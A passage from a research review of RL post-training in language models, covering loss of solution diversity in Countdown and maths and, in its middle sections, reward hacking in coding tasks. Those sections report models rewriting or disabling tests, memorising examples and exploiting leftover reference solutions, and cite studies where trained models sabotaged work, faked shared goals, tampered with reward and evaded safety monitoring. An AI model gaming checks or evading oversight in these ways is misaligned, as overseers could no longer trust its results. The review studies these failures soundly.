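| No opening | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| First number and operator | 0.113 | 0.212 |
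| Complete first calculation | 0.102 | 0.276 |

At step 275, the openings raised the success rate from 0.018 to 0.212, although they revealed nothing about the rest of the solution. At step 50, the success rate with the same openings was only 0.113, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it rarely started.

Three comparisons make the twelvefold increase less dramatic. Once the first number and operator are fixed, choosing the remaining steps at random would give a success rate of 0.070. On puzzles with four numbers, the model's success rate was only 0.049, against 0.013 by chance. In the GRPO model, supplying the opening raised success in the chosen family only from 0.104 to 0.188, and it lowered the chance of finding any valid solution from 0.434 to 0.354, since the model often chose a better opening on its own.

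The results also depend on how common a family used to be. In the PPO run, 28 families had made up at least 5% of openings at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When given these openings, the late model succeeded 52.9% of the time, about as often as the model at step 50 (47.5%). In a broader set of 276 families that the late model never used, it succeeded only 8.7% of the time.

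So training stopped the model from using the openings that used to be common, but largely preserved its ability to continue from them. For openings that were always rare, the model may have lost that ability or never had it.

An unused opening is evidence of lock-in only if it would earn at least as much reward as the openings the model prefers. On average, the late model finished 21.6% of attempts in the opening families it rarely started and 31.3% in the others, so part of the narrowing was a reasonable preference for openings it finished more often.

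The 33 lost puzzles are better candidates for lock-in, because the model's own openings no longer solved any of them. Zhou and Li took failed attempts at 32 of these puzzles and added a valid opening at the point where the model would try again. The model then found a valid solution 22.7% of the time. But it succeeded 11.7% of the time even without an added opening, which suggests it had failed partly because its answers ended too soon.

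### Which operators the model drops

When the model was about to write an operator, the probability of division fell from 0.094 at step 50 to 0.025 at step 275. Multiplication fell from 0.006 to 0.001. Subtraction rose from 0.088 to 0.156, and addition stayed near 0.81.

One reason may be that the training puzzles favor addition, as Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) point out about standard Countdown datasets in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* Dataset builders usually combine random numbers and keep only results from 1 to 99, which discards most products and quotients. There are also 120 ways to build A + B + C + D, but only one way to build A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). A model that rarely multiplies or divides would do reasonably well on such data.

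Park and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the form of the solution first, then finding numbers to fit it. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and some forms were still harder to learn than others. The table gives the smallest model's share of correct answers when the last operation was a division.

| Form of the solution | Example | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
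| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 0.88 |
| Three numbers on the left | (A × B + C) ÷ D | 0.77 |
| Three numbers on the right | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 0.61 |

The last form requires planning ahead. To make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, for example, the model can write 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), but it has to write "6 ÷" before the calculation that makes it useful. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of learning, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which forms are learned first.

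A model can also get better at using an opening without practicing it directly. Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on the form A ÷ B + C from the training data. The base model could already write such expressions but rarely did so where they solved the puzzle. It learned to use them correctly while training on the other forms.

### Bringing the openings back

If the late model can still finish neglected solutions, changing how it starts should recover some of them. Zhou and Li tried several ways of changing the start without further training, on 100 puzzles with 64 samples each.

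| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Force a different first operator | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix in the step-50 model's predictions while reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average layers 20–28 with those from step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Take half the samples from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

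Asking for another method barely helped. Forcing a different operator did not help either, perhaps because an operator is useful only with suitable numbers. Averaging the parameters of nine late layers with their values at step 50 produced the best single model, raising coverage by 37% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

However, stopping training earlier might have worked about as well. The ordinary checkpoint at step 150 had a pass@1 of 0.323 and a coverage of 0.152, but it was measured with five times as many samples per puzzle, so the averaged model might do better with equal sampling.

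Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and a stronger version of this method recovered more variety than the table suggests. In a separate test with 320 samples per puzzle, Zhou and Li raised the temperature to 2.0 and excluded tokens less than 5% as likely as the most likely one. Coverage rose from 0.108 to 0.194, but accuracy (pass@1) fell from 0.284 to 0.238.

Dang and colleagues had already averaged checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, where longer training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k. Averaging all the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint improved both measures, which raising the temperature alone did not do. The averaged model also improved more steadily than the late checkpoint when they trained further with GRPO.

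Sampling from several checkpoints can help on ordinary mathematics too. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided 64 samples among eight checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Compared with taking all 64 from the last checkpoint, this raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points, or about six problems out of thirty. The gain on AIME 2025 was about four points.

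### Larger models and longer problems

The detailed evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and two 3-billion-parameter models, and the PPO run used a single random seed. Countdown solutions are also short, with only six to ten tokens after the opening. To see whether the pattern extends further, Zhou and Li examined larger models on six mathematics benchmarks. Nobody can list every solution to these problems, so they treated the first calculation in each answer as its opening and measured how varied these calculations were.

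| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Entropy of the first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.207 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after reinforcement learning | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.711 |

Both models used fewer openings after reinforcement learning. On one arithmetic problem about cookies, the 7B base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After training, none of its 64 answers did, and 53 set up the same equation. But pass@64 did not fall for either model, so the narrowing did no visible harm at that number of samples. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports a similar result on GSM8K, where GRPO reduced variety with all three random seeds but pass@8 and pass@32 showed no detectable difference between training methods.

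Unused openings also still seem to work in these models. When Zhou and Li gave the trained 7B model first calculations that only the base model had used, it reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Countdown, because on a long problem the model can change course after the first calculation.

Even the first token of an answer can become much more predictable than its effect on accuracy justifies. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. The most probable first token had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most probable had about one in 77,000. Yet the model answered correctly 87.7% of the time after the most probable token and 85.4% after the twentieth. GRPO made the most probable token even more probable.

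On harder problems, a dominant opening can improve accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the number of distinct openings fell from 15.6 to 3.2, and the trained model consistently began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3%.

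Later choices contributed more to the gain in accuracy than the opening did. When the base model wrote the answers but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed (about 4% of positions), pass@1 rose to 18.4%. In a larger test, this combination solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore did not require losing as much variety as the trained model did.

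### Does fine-tuning before reinforcement learning protect variety?

The 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models that Zhou and Li tested on the six benchmarks went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 first went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and reinforcement learning then narrowed its openings much less. Zhou and Li found that pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613 and pass@64 from 0.781 to 0.828 between the fine-tuned model and the final one, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.189 to 1.137.

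This comparison starts after fine-tuning, so it misses any variety lost before then. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety in OLMo 3's outputs from the base model onwards on 15 tasks. The version trained for long reasoning lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning and regained four points during reinforcement learning. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

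The two findings are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers, and a model can reach similar answers through different first calculations. The versions without fine-tuning were also less accurate on GSM8K, at 50% to 61% compared with 93% for the long-reasoning version, so they may have kept more variety partly because they had learned less.

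The examples used in fine-tuning also affect coverage. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown solutions from their solver. Coverage was 0.471 with one solution per puzzle and 0.709 with up to four, where pass@1 was 0.333. The late GRPO model, which learned without seeing the solver's solutions, had a coverage of only 0.268 but a higher pass@1 of 0.429. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite on tasks that involve search queries, where supervised fine-tuning collapsed strategy diversity and reinforcement learning preserved more of it.

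In Countdown, starting with a model that produced varied solutions did not prevent later narrowing. Zhou and Li used GRPO to train the model with 0.709 solution coverage for another 500 steps, and the entropy of its answers averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100. They did not report its final coverage, so it is unclear how many of the extra solutions remained.

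## Reward hacks in coding tasks

The Countdown checker accepts only valid solutions. Programming tasks often have weaker checkers, which run the model's code against tests that the model may be able to see or change. A reward hack that passes these tests competes with honest solutions like any other strategy. Models seldom try such hacks at first, but a loophole, once found, may work on every problem.

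*Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which a model could find reference solutions still stored in its working environment. On one set of coding tasks, 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts used this loophole. An attempt that used it was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not.

When a hack takes over because it gets more reward than honest solutions, training is following the reward, so this is not lock-in. Lock-in can occur after someone closes the loophole, if the model keeps using the hack even though honest solutions now get more reward.

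### When hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs with more than 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. In 305 runs, the model could supply its own tests. In the other 20, it could pass by memorising the examples in the problem statement. A successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution.

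Here, the onset of hacking means the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. In the runs where models could supply their own tests, failed attempts to hack and correct solutions with rigged tests also count as hacks. Onset therefore measures how often the model tries to hack, which can differ from how much reward it gains by hacking.

Models that hacked more before training did not always reach onset sooner, and in one comparison the model that hacked more took much longer. Starting probability may still matter, because models can also differ in how often they solve problems honestly and how easily a hack spreads from one problem to the next.

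The effect of starting probability is clearer when the model and the task stay the same. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward for using a particular word that was not in the prompt.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
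|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The three lowest starting rates match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so their exact values are uncertain. Overall, though, rarer strategies took longer to spread, which fits the earlier results on film quotations.

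Chance also strongly affects when reward hacking begins. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times, split the ten runs into two sets of five, and used the median onset of one set to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%, and it reached 44.5% for a recipe that left the most hack-prone problems until last.

### Simulating a run before training

Because onset depends on both the recipe and chance, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts a range of possible onsets. For each training problem, the simulator stores the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack or anything else. The starting values come from 1,024 answers per problem that the model gives before training. Each simulated training step has four parts:

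1. The simulator takes the problems that the planned recipe would use at this step and randomly draws how many rollouts of each kind they produce.
2. It compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It uses the results to calculate an update for every problem, including those outside the current batch.
4. It smooths the update over recent steps, scales it by the learning rate and adjusts the probabilities.

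The adjustments apply to logits. Each problem has one logit for correct answers and one for hacks, both measured relative to "anything else". Let Δ be the change in these logits since training began. Before smoothing, the update is

g = A · Δ + b

where A strengthens or weakens the changes so far and b adds new ones. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn. For every pair of problems, the simulator also learns how strongly a hack or a correct answer on one affects the other.

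For example, suppose 1% of the rollouts on a problem are hacks, 19% are correct and 80% are neither. If training adds 5 to the hacking logit and leaves the other two unchanged, the ratio of hacks to "neither" rollouts rises 148-fold, and hacks make up 60% of all rollouts.

A rare hack has to spread from one problem to others to take over a run. In a typical run where models could supply their own tests, each step used 16 of 992 problems, so one pass took 62 steps. Runs with the larger model averaged about 190 steps, or about three passes. A rare hack could hardly take over in so few passes if the model had to discover it separately on each problem.

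Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of the eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. They simulated each recipe 100 times.

| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
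| Penalty for errors in predicting early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator predicted median onsets better than five real runs did, but it was barely better for early ones. Part of its lead on the median may come from averaging over 100 simulated runs, since the median of five real runs is noisy. One recipe with a lower learning rate had an error of exactly zero in both columns. This would happen if hacking never took over, because the researchers then count the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

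The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities took about a million answers, roughly as many as twenty training runs produce. But generating answers takes less compute than training on them, and the estimates can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model.

The simulator also estimates which problems spread hacking most. In the runs where models could memorise the examples, wrong solutions that happened to fit them were common at first, and deliberate memorisation was much rarer. Yet memorisation came to dominate, and the three most influential problems all involved similar shortcuts. Memorisation probably spread because a memorised answer fits the examples every time, while a flawed solution fits them only by luck.

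### More rollouts and easier problems first

Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make reward hacking start after fewer training steps. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include a rare hack. But fewer steps do not necessarily mean fewer rollouts. If hacking started after half as many steps with 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16, the model would still have generated twice as many rollouts by then.

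Training on easy problems before hard ones also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when honest successes are too scarce to compete with hacks.

GRPO's advantage formula shows why a scarcity of honest solutions could favor hacking. While hacks are rare, the success rate on a problem is close to the honest success rate. If we ignore the small reward for code that compiles, a hack therefore gets an advantage of about 4.4 on a problem the model solves honestly 5% of the time, 1 on a problem it solves half the time, and 0.23 on one it solves 95% of the time.

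The researchers also designed several problem orders by hand and used the simulator to choose four of them. In real training, onset with these four came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and honest accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison doesn't include the designs they rejected, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from choosing with the simulator and how much from the designs themselves.

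### Testing the scarcity explanation

Wu and Tang (2026) tested this more directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They used GRPO to train Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and a 3-billion-parameter Llama on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite the tests, but the prompt never told them to.

Both models went through three phases with all five random seeds. In the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the code, and the code failed them. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now the new tests accepted any code. Although the models had often rewritten tests from the start, this strategy became dominant only once they could carry it out successfully.

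To test whether a shortage of honest rewards caused hacking to return, Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts. In both models, hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. This is good evidence for the scarcity explanation, because the limit reduced the reinforcement of honest solutions without making hacks easier. Switching to easy and medium problems prevented the takeover in Phi-4-mini but not in Llama, which still solved fewer of them.

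In Prime Intellect's experiments, hacking spread fastest when the model either almost always failed the visible task or had already mastered it. The visible task was to follow writing instructions, and the hidden word was now "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when there was only one very easy instruction, and 77 when there were seven instructions on which the model could improve gradually.

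The result for very easy tasks may not carry over to coding. "Silver" earned reward on top of the reward for the task, so it gave the model an advantage even when every answer followed the instructions. In the LeetCode experiments, hacks and correct solutions earned the same reward, so a hack would gain nothing on a problem the model always solved.

### A few hacks in the training examples

Many training recipes fine-tune a model on solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few hacks among these solutions can have a large effect. In the paper's version of Countdown, the model edits a file that contains the puzzle and another that checks the answer. It can solve the puzzle, change it into an easier one or disable the check.

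Without fine-tuning on solutions, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the check, as is common practice, so successful hacks remained in the data. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

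After fine-tuning on these examples, the models still rarely hacked. But during reinforcement learning, hacking peaked at 80% to 90% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

The examples also seem to have influenced which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without examples, changed the puzzle. These are different models, though, so the examples may not be the only cause.

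Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked even after fine-tuning, and the hacking rate of Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. To test whether a higher share of hacks in the training data would change this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking consistently rose most slowly with the 5% share, but in Llama-3.2-3B it eventually reached about 80% with all three shares.

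The smallest of these sets contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, yet Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on it than after training on the original data. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. One possible reason is that the original data also contained more than 15,000 honest solutions, which may have strengthened the model's tendency to solve tasks honestly instead of hacking.

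### Why some hacks appear sooner than others

Outside coding, the reward often comes from another language model that grades each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to such a grader. In each run, answers with one chosen feature earned a bonus of 0.5. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on general instructions and on health questions.

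Unlike Deng and colleagues, they measured onset as the point when the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, dividing the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a poor answer has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
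|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Words of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, features with a higher odds ratio took over sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcing good answers also reinforces whatever features they contain. A feature more common in poor answers has to overcome this effect before its bonus can make it spread. However, the table covers only six runs, and starting frequency may explain some of the differences. Two other combinations of task and feature never led to hacking, and the researchers suspect those features were too rare.

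Hacks also differ in how fast they spread after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps, but the fixed structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. Even when the researchers asked for this structure, the untrained model produced it correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The structure therefore earned its bonus less reliably, as a sound method does when a model executes it badly.

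The base model can also determine which of several hacks a model comes to favor. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on documents about their coding environment, then used GRPO with tests that had three known loopholes. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B came to favor one loophole, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favored another.

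### Closing the loophole

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems, using incomplete tests with three loopholes. At first the model improved at solving the problems honestly, and its pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100. That rate then fell to 12% as hacking rose to about 65%. Honest solving came first but did not persist, because hacking earned more reward. Honest solving can recover quickly after a loophole closes, but hacking can also return quickly if the loophole reopens.

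The researchers made copies of the model at about step 180, when 40% of its rollouts were hacks, and continued training each copy with a different reward. One copy received reward only for passing the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while honest solutions recovered to nearly half of all rollouts.

After 80 steps with the honest reward, Beigi and colleagues brought back the incomplete tests. Hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They attribute the faster return to knowledge that the honest reward had not removed. When shown examples of hacks, the model could still explain in about 73% of cases that the solution was wrong, that the tests would accept it, and why.

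The hacks that remained in 3% of rollouts (6 of 200) may explain much of the faster return. In the original run, the model first had to discover the loopholes, but this time it was already using them. A fairer comparison would measure how long hacking took to rise from 3% to 25% in the original run.

When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the remaining one. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of rollouts contained that type of hack, depending on which loophole was still open. Finding every loophole is difficult, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

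Recovery could be much slower once hacking has completely taken over. In Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the time when it could rewrite the tests. When it couldn't, it solved only 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never been able to hack during training. If every problem were equally hard, about 18% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one honest success. Wu and Tang did not continue training with the loophole closed, so we don't know how long honest solving would take to return.

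### How far hacking spreads

Hacking learned on one task can carry over to others, even when it has to take a different form. Khalifa and colleagues tested their Countdown models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
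| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

On Countdown, models hacked by changing the puzzle or the check, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their code, so they had apparently learned something more general than a single trick. The HumanEval percentages are less certain than those for Countdown because another language model identified the HumanEval hacks, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

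Some of the increase in hacking could come from ordinary training on code. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on hackable tasks that involved using tools, then tested them on programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. One model hacked 52% of the time, compared with 0.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning on code, which helps to rule out ordinary training as the cause for that model. The other hacked 13% of the time, compared with 6.4%, so training on hackable tasks made much less difference.

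The spread of hacking also depends on the model family and perhaps on how similar the loopholes are. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and the researchers had trouble getting Qwen3 models to hack. They suspect that these models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. Fine-tuned GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Yet Qwen3 models hacked widely in Deng and colleagues' experiments, where every problem in a run had the same loophole, which may have helped the hacking spread.

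A model can copy another model's hack without further training. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten accepted programs written by their trained Qwen model as references for new problems. Claude Opus 4.7 then used one of the known hacks in 85% of its programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 was imitating examples in its prompt, so the result doesn't show that it acquired a lasting habit.

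In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model learned to hack in coding environments that the company uses to train its own models. The model also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage work and pretend to share its developers' goals. It had first trained on synthetic documents, a technique that other researchers have used to teach models about loopholes before reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later paper that describes this study, found hacking without such extreme behavior when reinforcement learning was the only training, as its title indicates.

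In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Anthropic researchers describe training a large model in 2026 on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. Its misbehavior seemed aimed at earning reward on the current task, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond that task.

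## Strategies found late in training

In the coding experiments, hacks displaced honest solutions because the hacks earned more reward. A better honest strategy can also displace an early honest one. But researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning finds new strategies or only makes the base model's existing ones more frequent. The dispute began with comparisons of pass@k.

### The dispute over many attempts

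Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

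A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, especially if it gets many attempts. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model had sound solutions to five of six such problems, and the trained model to four of six.

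They conclude that the base model was already capable of the trained models' reasoning, and that training made this reasoning more frequent while making other solutions unreachable. Their results support this for most problems. But pass@k is averaged over a benchmark, so it can hide changes on individual problems. If training makes ten new problems solvable and ten old ones unsolvable, pass@k stays the same.

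### Problems gained and problems lost

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) recorded for each problem whether the original model, the trained model, both or neither found at least one correct answer, usually in thousands of attempts.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
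| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Most problems were neither lost nor gained, and on these, training mainly made correct answers more frequent. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL's first version succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its base model in 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. ProRL periodically resets its reference policy, but the resets did not prevent a net loss in this case.

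The losses can depend on the training method, even with the same model and dataset. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, then tested both versions on Minerva with 256 attempts per question. The supervised fine-tuning version gained 28 questions and lost 18, while the DAPO version gained 12 and lost 34.

They also followed a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, and report that some gains were temporary. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the number of solved problems rose during training but ended lower than it started. Each rise was only one problem, however, which could easily be luck. The losses are clearer on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where they grew from 22 problems at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the gains shrank from 13 to 5.

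Luck affects such counts. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, 256 attempts will miss it 46% of the time, so the problem can switch between solved and unsolved even when the model hasn't changed. To address this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted how many of the 256 answers were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on 976 others. The base model had solved 711 of these and missed 265.

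| After 20 passes | Problems | With at least 2 correct answers | With at least 5 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost | 152 | 91 | 32 |

The last two columns count correct answers from whichever model solved the problem. If the success rate on a problem had not changed, the chance that all the correct answers came from one particular model would be 50% for one correct answer, about 25% for two and 3% for five.

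A simpler check is also to compare gains with losses, which would be equally common on average if only luck separated the two tests. Losses were four times as common, so most of them must be real. The evidence for gains is thinner, because only three of the 38 problems had five or more correct answers. It is somewhat stronger over the whole run, in which the model solved 134 of the 265 missed problems at one or more of six checkpoints, and 68 at two checkpoints in a row.

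Chen and colleagues describe these problems as ones the base model "cannot reach at all", but 256 failed attempts don't establish that. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 256 about 8% of the time. Some of the gains may therefore be rare successes that training made more common.

The gains also came early, and longer training on the same problems mostly made the model lose solutions it already had. After two passes the model had gained 70 problems, almost twice as many as at the end. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

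In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Under ordinary GRPO the model would learn nothing from these groups, but here each failure counted as −1, which made the sampled wrong answer less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, apparently because making common mistakes less likely freed enough probability for rare correct answers to appear. This is evidence that the losses come from how a run distributes its updates rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

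### Combined steps in a rewriting task

Pass@k can't show whether a solution uses a new strategy, since a model may find a new way to reach an answer it could already get. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they knew everything the model had learned in pretraining and could check each step of its solutions.

The task uses rules that replace a short string with a single letter. For example, three of the rules are nd → q, iq → s and qs → a. To reduce the word ndiq to the letter a, a model can apply them one at a time:

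ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model can also combine rules. A macro step applies several rules in sequence as a single step, such as replacing `nds` with `a` (`nd` becomes `q`, then `qs` becomes `a`). A parallel step applies independent rules at once, such as turning `ndiq` directly into `qs`.

The researchers pretrained a small transformer on random chains of single-rule steps, some shortening the word and some lengthening it, with no combined steps. They then trained it using GRPO with groups of four. The model had to reduce a word to a particular letter, and it received a reward of 1 if it ended on that letter in the right format and 0 otherwise. The checker did not test whether the intermediate steps followed the rules.

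An answer could have at most 256 tokens. Answers written in single-rule steps fit within this limit on 60% of the training problems, were one step too long on another 20%, and were two steps too long on the remaining 20%.

At first, successful solutions consisted mostly of single-rule steps, and training made these more reliable. Macro steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps spread later. The model found new macros throughout training, most rapidly around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of its macro steps reused macros it had found earlier.

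A run of 2,000 iterations would have ended before the change and might have looked like lock-in. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Solving these problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the token limit, so the trained model must have relied on shortcuts.

### Why training on correct answers levelled off

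Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, uses only the model's own correct answers. The model improved faster than it did with GRPO at first, but then levelled off. The gap between the two methods was largest on the hardest problems.

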